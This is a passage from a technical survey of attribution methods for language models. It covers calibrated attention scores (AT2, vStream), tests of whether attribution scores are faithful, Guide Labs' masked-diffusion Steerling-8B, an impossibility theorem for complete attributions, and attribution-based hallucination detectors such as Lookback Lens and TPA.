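$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s), \qquad a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives source $s$, averaged over the response tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. The table shows a made-up example with two heads.

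| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score with coefficients 2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

If head 2 mostly attends to sinks, the plain average wrongly ranks B first, and the learned coefficients correct the order.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from 2,000 training examples. They make 32 random ablations of each example, much as ContextCite does, but they remove a source by blocking all attention to it. For each ablation, they add up the scores of the remaining sources. They then train the coefficients, which start out equal, to increase the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of the original response.

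ContextCite fits a weight for each source in a prompt, so it has to run new ablations for every prompt. AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024) and reuses them for every prompt, though they must be learned separately for each model. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Accuracy and speed

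Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on supplied documents and on the reasoning that some models write before an answer. They used 400 examples from each test dataset. They trained one version of AT2 on the same kind of task as the test and another on general data.

| Text that receives credit | Models | Test data | General training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied documents | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | Dolly 15k |
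| Written reasoning and any supplied text | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | DROP, Global Opinions QA | AGIEval |

The evaluation used the same two measures as ContextCite's, the top-$k$ log-probability drop (with $k = 5$) and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat gradient size and the plain average of attention weights. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure did with many ablations per example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did poorly. The version trained on general data did about as well as the task-specific one. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences. ContextCite's procedure used at most 256 sampled ablations, so these results do not compare AT2 with exhaustive removal.

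When a model uses an efficient attention implementation such as FlashAttention, which never stores attention weights, AT2 must recompute them from saved vectors. Even so, scoring a response took less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes for similar accuracy, which makes AT2 more than 60 times as fast for each response.

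Training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes, the same number as explaining 2,000 responses with 32 ablations each. AT2 therefore saves computation only when explaining more than about 2,000 responses from the same model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score under a stability assumption, with the aim of saving computation without such training.

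On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest and generating the answer again also improved the answers, more than selecting passages with 32 ablations per question did.

AT2 has two limits that matter for detecting errors. Like ContextCite, it adds up separate scores, so it handles repeated facts poorly. The attention weights at each step are also the same whichever token the model then picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both. If it then writes "dog", the scores may highlight a passage that supports "cat".

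### Calibration on new inputs

The same approach could work for other easily computed signals that a model produces for each source. An investigator measures the effects of interventions on a sample of inputs, fits the signal to those effects, and tests its predictions against interventions on new inputs. Without that test, there is no evidence that the signal measures influence. The scores are still predictions of an ablation's effect, and they are only as reliable as tests on similar inputs show them to be.

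*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to models that reason about images. Its method, vStream, divides an image into regions and learns one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

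| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Drop after removing top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

vStream matched AttnLRP at about a hundredth of the running time. However, random scores should have a rank correlation near 0 with the true effects, so the 0.31 suggests that something in the evaluation inflates the first column. The drops in log-probability are easier to interpret, and they show the same large gap between averaged and calibrated attention.

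Calibration transferred only partly between tasks. Coefficients learned on one of five task types scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on new examples of that type, but between 0.53 and 0.65 on the other types. Training on a mixture restored the scores to between 0.69 and 0.75. AT2's general training data was also varied, which may be why its coefficients transferred well.

Kang and colleagues learned the coefficients only from examples where the model's final answer was correct. On new examples, the match between predicted and measured effects stayed stable when the model reasoned correctly, but worsened about a fifth of the way through reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. A hallucination detector would rely on the scores in exactly these cases. Kang and colleagues suggest that the worsening match could be an early warning, but measuring it requires the ablations that vStream was designed to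 avoid.

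## Testing whether attribution scores are faithful

AT2 and vStream learn their scores from ablations, on the assumption that removing a source shows how much it mattered. Most tests of faithfulness rely on the same assumption. Their results depend on which tokens the tester removes, what replaces them and how the tester summarises the change in the target.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Let $f(x)$ be the target for the full input and $r$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The comprehensiveness measure of DeYoung and colleagues is then $f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$, and their sufficiency measure is the drop when only the top tokens remain:

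$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A higher number is better for comprehensiveness and a lower one for sufficiency.

Both measures depend on $k$. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this by using every value of $k$. A deletion curve removes the tokens one by one, starting from the highest score, and records the target after each removal. An insertion curve starts with all the tokens removed and restores them in the same order. If $r_k$ is the set of the top $k$ tokens out of $K$, the average heights of the curves are

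$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(r_k)$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports the average drop across the deletion steps, so a higher number is better there.

These tests can disagree about the same prompt. Suppose a model continues "French people come from France, whose capital is" with "Paris". The table gives made-up probabilities of "Paris" when only some of the three main words are present. The other words stay in place.

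| Main words present | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| French, France, capital | 0.90 |
| France, capital | 0.85 |
| French, capital | 0.80 |
| French, France | 0.30 |
| France | 0.25 |
| French | 0.20 |
| capital | 0.02 |
| None | 0.00 |

Ranking A orders the words "France", "capital", "French", while ranking B orders them "France", "French", "capital". Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top two words.

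| Test | Better if | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Ranking B scores better on both tests that remove the top-ranked words, because no clue to the country remains, but Ranking A scores better on both tests that keep those words, because "France" and "capital" together are enough to produce the answer. The tests disagree because "French" and "France" carry overlapping information. A study that reports only deletion results would therefore favour methods that find every word conveying the same fact, even if they rank other necessary words low.

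### Randomisation checks

A randomisation check tests whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the trained parameters $\theta$ with random ones, $\tilde\theta$, computes the scores again and measures the rank correlation between the two sets:

$$\rho\big(\phi(f_\theta, x),\; \phi(f_{\tilde\theta}, x)\big)$$

If a method still gives "France" the highest score in a network with random parameters, the score reflects the text or the network's design, not anything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018 and found that the heat maps from some popular methods hardly changed when the parameters were randomised. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which removes any real relation between input and output, and compared the scores with those from normal training.

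Even random scores would pass the check if they were drawn separately for each model, because the two sets of scores would be uncorrelated. The check can therefore rule a method out but can't show that its scores are accurate, which is why deletion tests also need a random ranking for comparison.

### Unfamiliar text

The main objection to deletion tests is that the model never trained on text with missing words. Removing "France" and "capital" from the example leaves "French people come from, whose is". The probability of "Paris" may fall because the model has lost information or because the text is so strange that its predictions become erratic, and the test measures only the total drop.

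Removing a word can lower the probability of the answer merely because it breaks the sentence, and this can change which method performs best. Suppose that removing "from" lowers the probability by 0.4 for this reason. A method that ranks "from" first would then do well, even though the word gives no information about the answer.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations replace each removed token with a neutral one to keep the length stable. The tests of CAGE, for example, used end-of-sequence tokens. Replacement keeps the other words in their positions, but a model rarely encounters several end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a sentence, so the input is still unfamiliar.

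### Natural replacements, soft masking and retraining

One solution is to replace the removed words with others that fit. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses language models to write fluent altered versions of the input. These versions resembled the tested model's training text, and different generators led to consistent results, whereas other ways of replacing tokens did not. Similarity to the training text mattered most for instruction-tuned models that had not been fine-tuned on the test task. The attribution methods also performed very differently on those models than on models fine-tuned for the task, so a ranking of methods from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

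Natural replacements also have a problem, because the new word adds information. Changing "France" to "Italy" in the example lowers the probability of "Paris" partly because "Italy" makes "Rome" more likely. The drop therefore measures the effect of switching countries rather than the effect of removing the country.

Soft masking changes the input less than removing whole tokens does. It randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, and the token's score determines how many are left unchanged. Zhao and Shan used this approach for soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out the flaw that an attribution method can get a better result simply because its scores leave more of the input intact.

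Suppose two methods rank three tokens identically, but one gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a sufficiency test uses each score as the share of that token's embedding numbers to keep, the first method keeps 80% of the numbers on average and the second keeps 20%. The first will probably do better, even though the rankings are the same. The paper's revised measures control how much information remains. With them, some methods picked out a small set of tokens that was nearly sufficient, others covered the evidence more broadly, and others gave high scores to many tokens without being selective. Because the methods have different strengths and weaknesses, naming a single overall winner would be misleading.

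Testers can retrain a model so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. In a procedure known as ROAR, they remove the highest-scoring features from every training example, train a new model on what remains and measure the loss of accuracy. But the new model may learn to use features that the original did not. If "French" and "France" usually occur together, a model trained without "France" can learn to rely on "French", and accuracy will hardly fall. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the data rather than which features the original model used. It also needs a new training run for each attribution method, which is impractical for large language models.

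*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids these repeated runs. It fine-tunes a model once on randomly masked text and uses that same model for both its task and the ablation tests. It applies statistical tests to check that masked inputs are no longer unusual for the model. The scores describe the fine-tuned model, so anyone who wants to explain an existing model has to use a modified version of it.

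### Making masks part of pretraining

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report by the company Guide Labs, extends masking to the whole of pretraining. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on randomisation checks, supervised the project. The report calls attribution scores faithful for a given set of interventions if they satisfy two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
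- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

For a logit, agreement means

$$\left| \Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell \right| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the change that the scores predict and $\xi$ the tolerance. If the scores predict that masking "France" will lower the logit of "Paris" by 6.5 and it actually falls by 7.0, agreement holds for a tolerance of 1 but not for 0.1. Plain gradients often fail this condition because they describe only tiny changes. Ordinary deletion tests fail validity.

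The training method is masked diffusion. Each step draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$. The model then learns to recover the original tokens from the remaining text by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_t)$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions and $x_t$ the partly masked text. Masked text is therefore familiar to the model, as validity requires.

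Later training could undo the model's adaptation to masked prompts. Instruction tuning for LLaDA, another masked diffusion model, masks only the answers, so that stage includes no masked prompts. The Guide Labs team masks the prompts too, but trains the model to predict only the answers. The version that users talk to therefore remains adapted to masked prompts.

The team used this recipe to build Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Guide Labs released the base model's weights in February 2026 with an announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and first published the technical report in June.

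### Validity without agreement

Training a model on masks makes ablation tests more meaningful, but a particular set of attribution scores may still disagree with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a token's input attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token, which is leave-one-out with a replacement the model saw in training. However, the team computes the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline.

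A passage's attribution score can differ from the effect of masking it. Suppose again that passages A and B state the same fact and that the logit rises by 4 if either or both are present. A simple function with this behaviour is $f = 4\min(a + b, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 (masked) to 1 (present). If $a$ and $b$ increase together, the gradient with respect to each is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives each passage a score of 2. But masking either passage alone does not change the logit, so the error for each passage is 2, even if the model handles masks perfectly.

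This error would disappear if only one token moved at a time while the others kept their real embeddings, because the score would then equal the measured drop. But two forward passes, one with the token and one with the mask in its place, give the same number without gradients.

At each position, the model is trained on either a mask or a real token, never on an embedding between the two. The technical report also describes the path from mask to token as a series of states on which the model trained, but this is true only of the path's two ends. The better baseline makes the starting point meaningful, but the path still passes through embeddings that were absent from training.

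The report illustrates its input scores with an example but gives no deletion, insertion or agreement results for them, and neither does the February announcement. Its four interpretability measures all concern concepts, such as "academic publishing", that the model uses as an intermediate step. Just before the output, the model splits its final vector into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that it learned on its own, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each logit is exactly the sum of these contributions. Changing a contribution at this point therefore changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount, but the sum doesn't show which prompt tokens activated a concept.

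In the base model, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88% of the total contribution size. This share doesn't measure how much of an output a person could understand, because it includes the unnamed concepts.

The team's experiments with steering provide some evidence for the validity condition. Steering adds a concept's vector to the model's internal vectors to make the model write about that concept. After pretraining, steering often produced poor text, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team added them. The team attributed this to the absence of such changes in training. It then ran the same additional training with and without practice on steering. A language model scored the results on scales from 0 to 2.

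| Additional training | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering practice | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| With steering practice | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Quality improved the most, as expected if practice makes an intervention less disruptive. However, the experiment used concept vectors, and only a similar comparison with masked prompt tokens would support the claim about input attribution.

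### The cost to capability

The technical report compares Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
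| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 11% below the average of the others, and the instruction-tuned version is 26% below. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so these gaps may not be due to interpretability alone.

Too much masking lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. During pretraining, the team gradually raised the typical masking rate from 20% to 80%, and the score peaked around the middle of the run, then fell by about a quarter. The team later compared two ways of setting the masking rate, starting from the same checkpoint, which scored 29.8%. Training with rates spread evenly between 0 and 100% raised the score to 41.6%, while rates centred on 80% lowered it to 28.0%. The final base model used evenly spread rates and scored 46.4%.

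The team also trained smaller models with and without the concept module and found that the drop in prediction quality from adding the module did not grow with scale. It made this comparison separately for diffusion models and models that write from left to right, and measured prediction errors differently for each type. The results therefore give little evidence of how much prediction quality drops when switching to masked diffusion, the part of the recipe that input attribution needs.

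### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness, without ablation tests, can't guarantee that attribution scores correctly answer a common kind of question: how would the output respond if one feature changed somewhat from its present value?

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have if its function stood alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the usual baselines meet both requirements. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

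- The question concerns a range of values around the actual input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

An example with one feature, $x$, shows why attribution scores can fail to predict the effect of a small change in the input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1 for two functions. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, rises from 0 with a slope of 1.5 until $x = 0.8$, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −1, so $g(1) = 1$. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline to the input, which is 1 for both functions. They therefore get the same score, even though increasing $x$ slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

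Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that reads the scores and decides between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the test correctly answers "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it correctly answers "rising". The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

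The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same score, like $f$ and $g$, so the test must treat them alike. If the test returns "falling" with probability 0.7, its sensitivity is at most 0.7 and its specificity at most 0.3, which is no better than a biased coin that ignores the model.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every test, Shapley-based scores and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it was sensitive to a feature. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. The experiments did not include language models.

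The theorem applies only to complete attribution methods, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is too broad. Plain gradients and leave-one-out are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients answer the question perfectly if the range is small enough.

The theorem also doesn't rule out useful scores for a particular trained model, since training may produce only a narrow part of the rich class that the proof assumes. It covers only ranges that exclude the baseline, so it doesn't apply to the effect of masking a token when the mask is the baseline. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 correctly predicts the effect of moving $x$ back to 0. With several features, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of masking them all, as the example of repeated passages showed.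 Completeness isn't necessary for a useful ranking, since Nguyen's scores on OLMoE failed it but usually beat random orderings in deletion tests.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For detecting sensitivity to one feature, $n$ random checks within the range never raise a false alarm and have a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

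where $\varepsilon$ is the size of change that matters, $\delta$ the width of the range and $L$ the steepest slope that the model can have. If the fraction is 0.1, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and in their example with 10 features it is about 20,000. For a single token, the equivalent question about masking needs only one additional run.

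### Planted ground truth

A more direct test would be to train a known dependence into a model and check whether the scores reflect it. For example, a developer could train a model to answer "blue" whenever the prompt contains "lantern". A faithful method should then give "lantern" a high score for "blue". The developer would already know that the answer depends on "lantern", so they wouldn't need to infer this from a deletion test.

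Such benchmarks appear to be rare for token scores in generative models. The subject-verb test of Arras and colleagues comes close, but its labels come from grammar rather than a deliberately planted dependence. In that test, AttnLRP did best on Llama and ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test metrics for explanations written in words. They edit a model so that they know which of two explanations matches its reasoning, then check whether a faithfulness metric scores that one higher. Across fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions, all the metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. Deletion and insertion scores are different metrics, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. But they need the same kind of check, because a ranking of attribution methods can be no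 more reliable than the metric used to produce it.

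## TPA: attributing hallucinated words in retrieval-based answers

TPA (Next Token Probability Attribution) is a method for detecting hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources, such as the retrieved documents and the feed-forward networks, and train a classifier on the results. They count a response as hallucinated if any of its content is inconsistent with the retrieved text, which they assume to be relevant and correct.

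The underlying idea, that unsupported words draw little on the supplied text, is older. Researchers first tested it on machine translation.

### Source contribution in machine translation

Each token that a translation model writes can depend on the source sentence, the tokens it has already written, or both. In machine translation, a hallucination is a translation that is partly or wholly unrelated to its source, even if it reads fluently.

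Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the two influences with a version of relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. They scaled the relevance for each token $t$ so that

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

When the researchers replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell sharply at every position, even if the false prefix was only one token long. They took this as a sign that the model had begun to hallucinate. The source's share also fell gradually during ordinary translations and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token, so a low share can be normal late in a text.

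Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, 2022) found a similar drop with ALTI+, a forward decomposition method. They induced hallucinations by adding a placeholder for an unknown word to the prefix, and the model then largely ignored the source. But the source's share was also much lower when a multilingual model translated English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. A threshold chosen for one language pair could therefore fail on another.

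Both studies induced errors artificially. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested ALTI+ on naturally occurring ones, using 3,415 professionally labelled German–English translations, of which 323 were hallucinations. The detector averaged the source's share over all tokens in a translation and flagged low values. The table compares this detector with the translation's log-probability and with LaBSE, an external model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. Fully detached translations contain nothing the source supports. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

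| Method | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 0.987 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.985 | 25.9% | 70.3% |

Source contribution more than doubled the precision for fully detached translations but gave no clear gain for hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging explains the lack of a clear general gain, since a few invented words hardly change the mean of a long sentence. The precision figures would also be lower in ordinary use. Ten earlier detection methods had selected suspicious translations for the test set from a pool of 1.8 million, so hallucinations were much more common in it than in normal output.

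*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) used the pattern of token contributions instead of a single average. Its detector outperformed strong text classifiers on labelled English–Chinese and German–English translations.

### Lookback Lens: attention to the context

In retrieval-augmented generation, the documents take the place of the source sentence. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure how much each attention head looks back at the context rather than at the new text. For each head at each step, the lookback ratio is

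$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

where $A$ is the average attention weight per token. They average the ratios over a span of text and pass them to a logistic regression, which gives each head its own coefficient. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so the detector has 1,024 inputs.

Because the ratio uses averages, it depends on the lengths of the document and the response. Suppose a 1,000-token document receives a total weight of 0.8 and 10 generated tokens share the other 0.2. The averages are 0.0008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.04. With 100 generated tokens and the same totals, it is 0.29. The first generated token has no earlier response to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), a more recent monitor based on attention maps, sets $A(\text{new})$ to zero for that token. The ratio is then 1 for every head, whatever the head attends to in the prompt.

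Chuang and colleagues collected answers and news summaries from Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated passages. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgements 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained on question answering. The hidden-state detector uses the model's internal vector at layer 28 instead of the attention weights.

| Test | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
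|---|---|---|
| Answers, marked passages | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Summaries, marked passages | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Answers, 8-token windows | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries, 8-token windows | 0.661 | 0.577 |

Testing on windows is more realistic because a detector in use has no information about where a hallucination begins and ends. On windows, the hidden-state detector was much better on the task it was trained on but lost most of its accuracy on the other task. Lookback Lens lost less, but its AUROC of 0.66 is still weak.

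Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide generation. The model generated eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selected the one it scored as best supported. The share of correct summaries on XSum, another news dataset, rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The detector has to score several tokens together because, as with AT2, the attention weights at one step are the same whichever token the model picks next.

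### Relevance scores and stored knowledge

*LRP4RAG* (2024) replaces attention with relevance propagation from the response to the context. Its simplest detector scales the relevance scores to between 0 and 1, averages them and applies a threshold. Fuller versions pass the scores to a trained classifier or a language model. Most later comparisons use RAGTruth, a set of language-model responses to retrieval prompts in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The language-model version reached F1 scores of 0.735 on responses from Llama 7B and 0.759 on responses from Llama 13B.

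*ReDeEP* (2024) combines two scores in a regression. One measures how much the attention heads that copy from the prompt use external context, and the other measures how much the feed-forward networks add from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The combination detected hallucinations better than either score alone. In tests by Lu and colleagues, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, 0.824 for Llama 2 13B and 0.729 for Llama 3 8B.

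Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, return to relevance propagation but score whole fragments of text. They split the prompt into sentences and the response into lines. For each line of the response, they average the relevance vectors of only its content words, such as nouns, verbs and names. They then link the line to each earlier fragment, using the highest relevance in that fragment as the strength of the link. AlignScore, a small language model, classifies the line as hallucinated or not based on the line and its most strongly linked fragments. The detector flags the response if the share of hallucinated lines exceeds a threshold.

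This method reached F1 scores of 0.766 and 0.818 on the Llama 7B and 13B responses, and masking its highest-ranked fragments changed the output more than masking random ones. However, the classifier that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned, AlignScore, had already been trained to compare texts for consistency. Their main comparison doesn't include the same classifier with fragments chosen by text similarity, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from attribution.

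The F1 scores may also not be comparable, because the results don't all seem to treat the same class as positive. Hu and colleagues discuss their threshold in terms of recall for correct responses, which suggests that they count correct responses as positive. At least one competing result must count hallucinated responses as positive. On Llama 13B, their table lists a recall of 89.47% and a precision of 43.01% for SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers. If the 590 correct responses were the positive class, those figures would require about 1,230 positive verdicts, but there are only 989 responses. The choice of class affects F1 even for a trivial detector. On this set, labelling every response correct would give an F1 of 0.75 with correct responses as positive, while labelling every response hallucinated would give only 0.57 with hallucinated responses as positive.

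### How TPA divides a probability

Lu and colleagues argue that the contest between documents and stored knowledge leaves out other parts of the model. TPA follows the residual stream from the token's embedding to the output and measures how each step changes the probability of the token that the model wrote. To do this, it applies a probe to the unfinished vector $h$:

$$\Phi(h, y) = \text{softmax}(h W_U)_y$$

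$y$ is the written token and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The probe gives the probability $y$ would have if the model multiplied $h$ by $W_U$ straight away.

If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h^{(\ell)}_{\text{mid}}$ is the vector between that layer's attention and feed-forward steps, their contributions are

$$\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{(\ell)} = \Phi(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{mid}}, y) - \Phi(h^{(\ell-1)}, y), \qquad \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{(\ell)} = \Phi(h^{(\ell)}, y) - \Phi(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{mid}}, y)$$

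TPA assigns the embedding the first probed value, $\Phi(h^{(0)}, y)$. The model normalises its last vector before computing the output, and TPA assigns this normalisation the difference between the actual probability $P(y)$ and the last probed value.

Suppose a retrieved document says a museum opened in 1931, and a two-layer model writes "1931" with probability 0.80. The table gives made-up probe values for this example.

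| Point in the network | Probability of "1931" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After attention, layer 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After feed-forward, layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After attention, layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After feed-forward, layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Output, after final normalisation | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The changes add up to 0.80 because every intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

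$$P(y) = \Phi(h^{(0)}, y) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{(\ell)}\right) + \left[P(y) - \Phi(h^{(L)}, y)\right]$$

The attention contributions still have to be traced to the text. TPA first splits each one among the layer's heads:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{att}} \cdot \frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_h$ is the amount that head $h$ adds to the logit of the written token. If two heads in layer 2 add 2 and 1 to the logit of "1931", they receive 73% and 27% of the 0.30, or 0.22 and 0.08.

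TPA then divides each head's credit among the question, the retrieved documents, the earlier response and the latest token, in proportion to the head's attention weights. Suppose the two heads have the following weights.

| Head | Credit | Question | Documents | Earlier response | Latest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The documents' share is 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.21. If both heads in layer 1 attend only to the latest token, the 0.80 divides into 0.21 for the documents, 0.06 for the question, 0.02 for the earlier response, 0.06 for the latest token, 0.15 for the feed-forward networks, 0.30 for the final normalisation and 0 for the embedding.

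### From seven numbers to a verdict

Heavy reliance on the feed-forward networks is normal for a word like "the" but more suspicious for a name. TPA therefore labels each word with one of 18 parts of speech and averages the seven numbers separately for each part of speech. In the example, "1931" is a numeral, so TPA averages its numbers with those of the other numerals in the response. Every token in a word receives that word's label.

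This produces 7 × 18 = 126 numbers per response, with zeros for parts of speech that don't occur. Five classifiers built from decision trees then vote on whether the response is hallucinated. TPA computes scores for every token, but it classifies the response as a whole and doesn't identify the invented words.

Lu and colleagues tested TPA on RAGTruth prompts with five models. The table compares it with NoVo, which had the highest AUROC of the competing methods on each model. NoVo uses the lengths of the vectors that certain attention heads produce, without attributing anything to the text. The column headed "TPA, no grouping" shows results for a version that averages the seven numbers over all words. Lu and colleagues did not report results for this version on Qwen3 8B.

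| Model | AUROC, NoVo | AUROC, TPA | F1, NoVo | F1, TPA, no grouping | F1, TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.784 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.800 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.792 | 0.824 | 0.547 | – | 0.601 |

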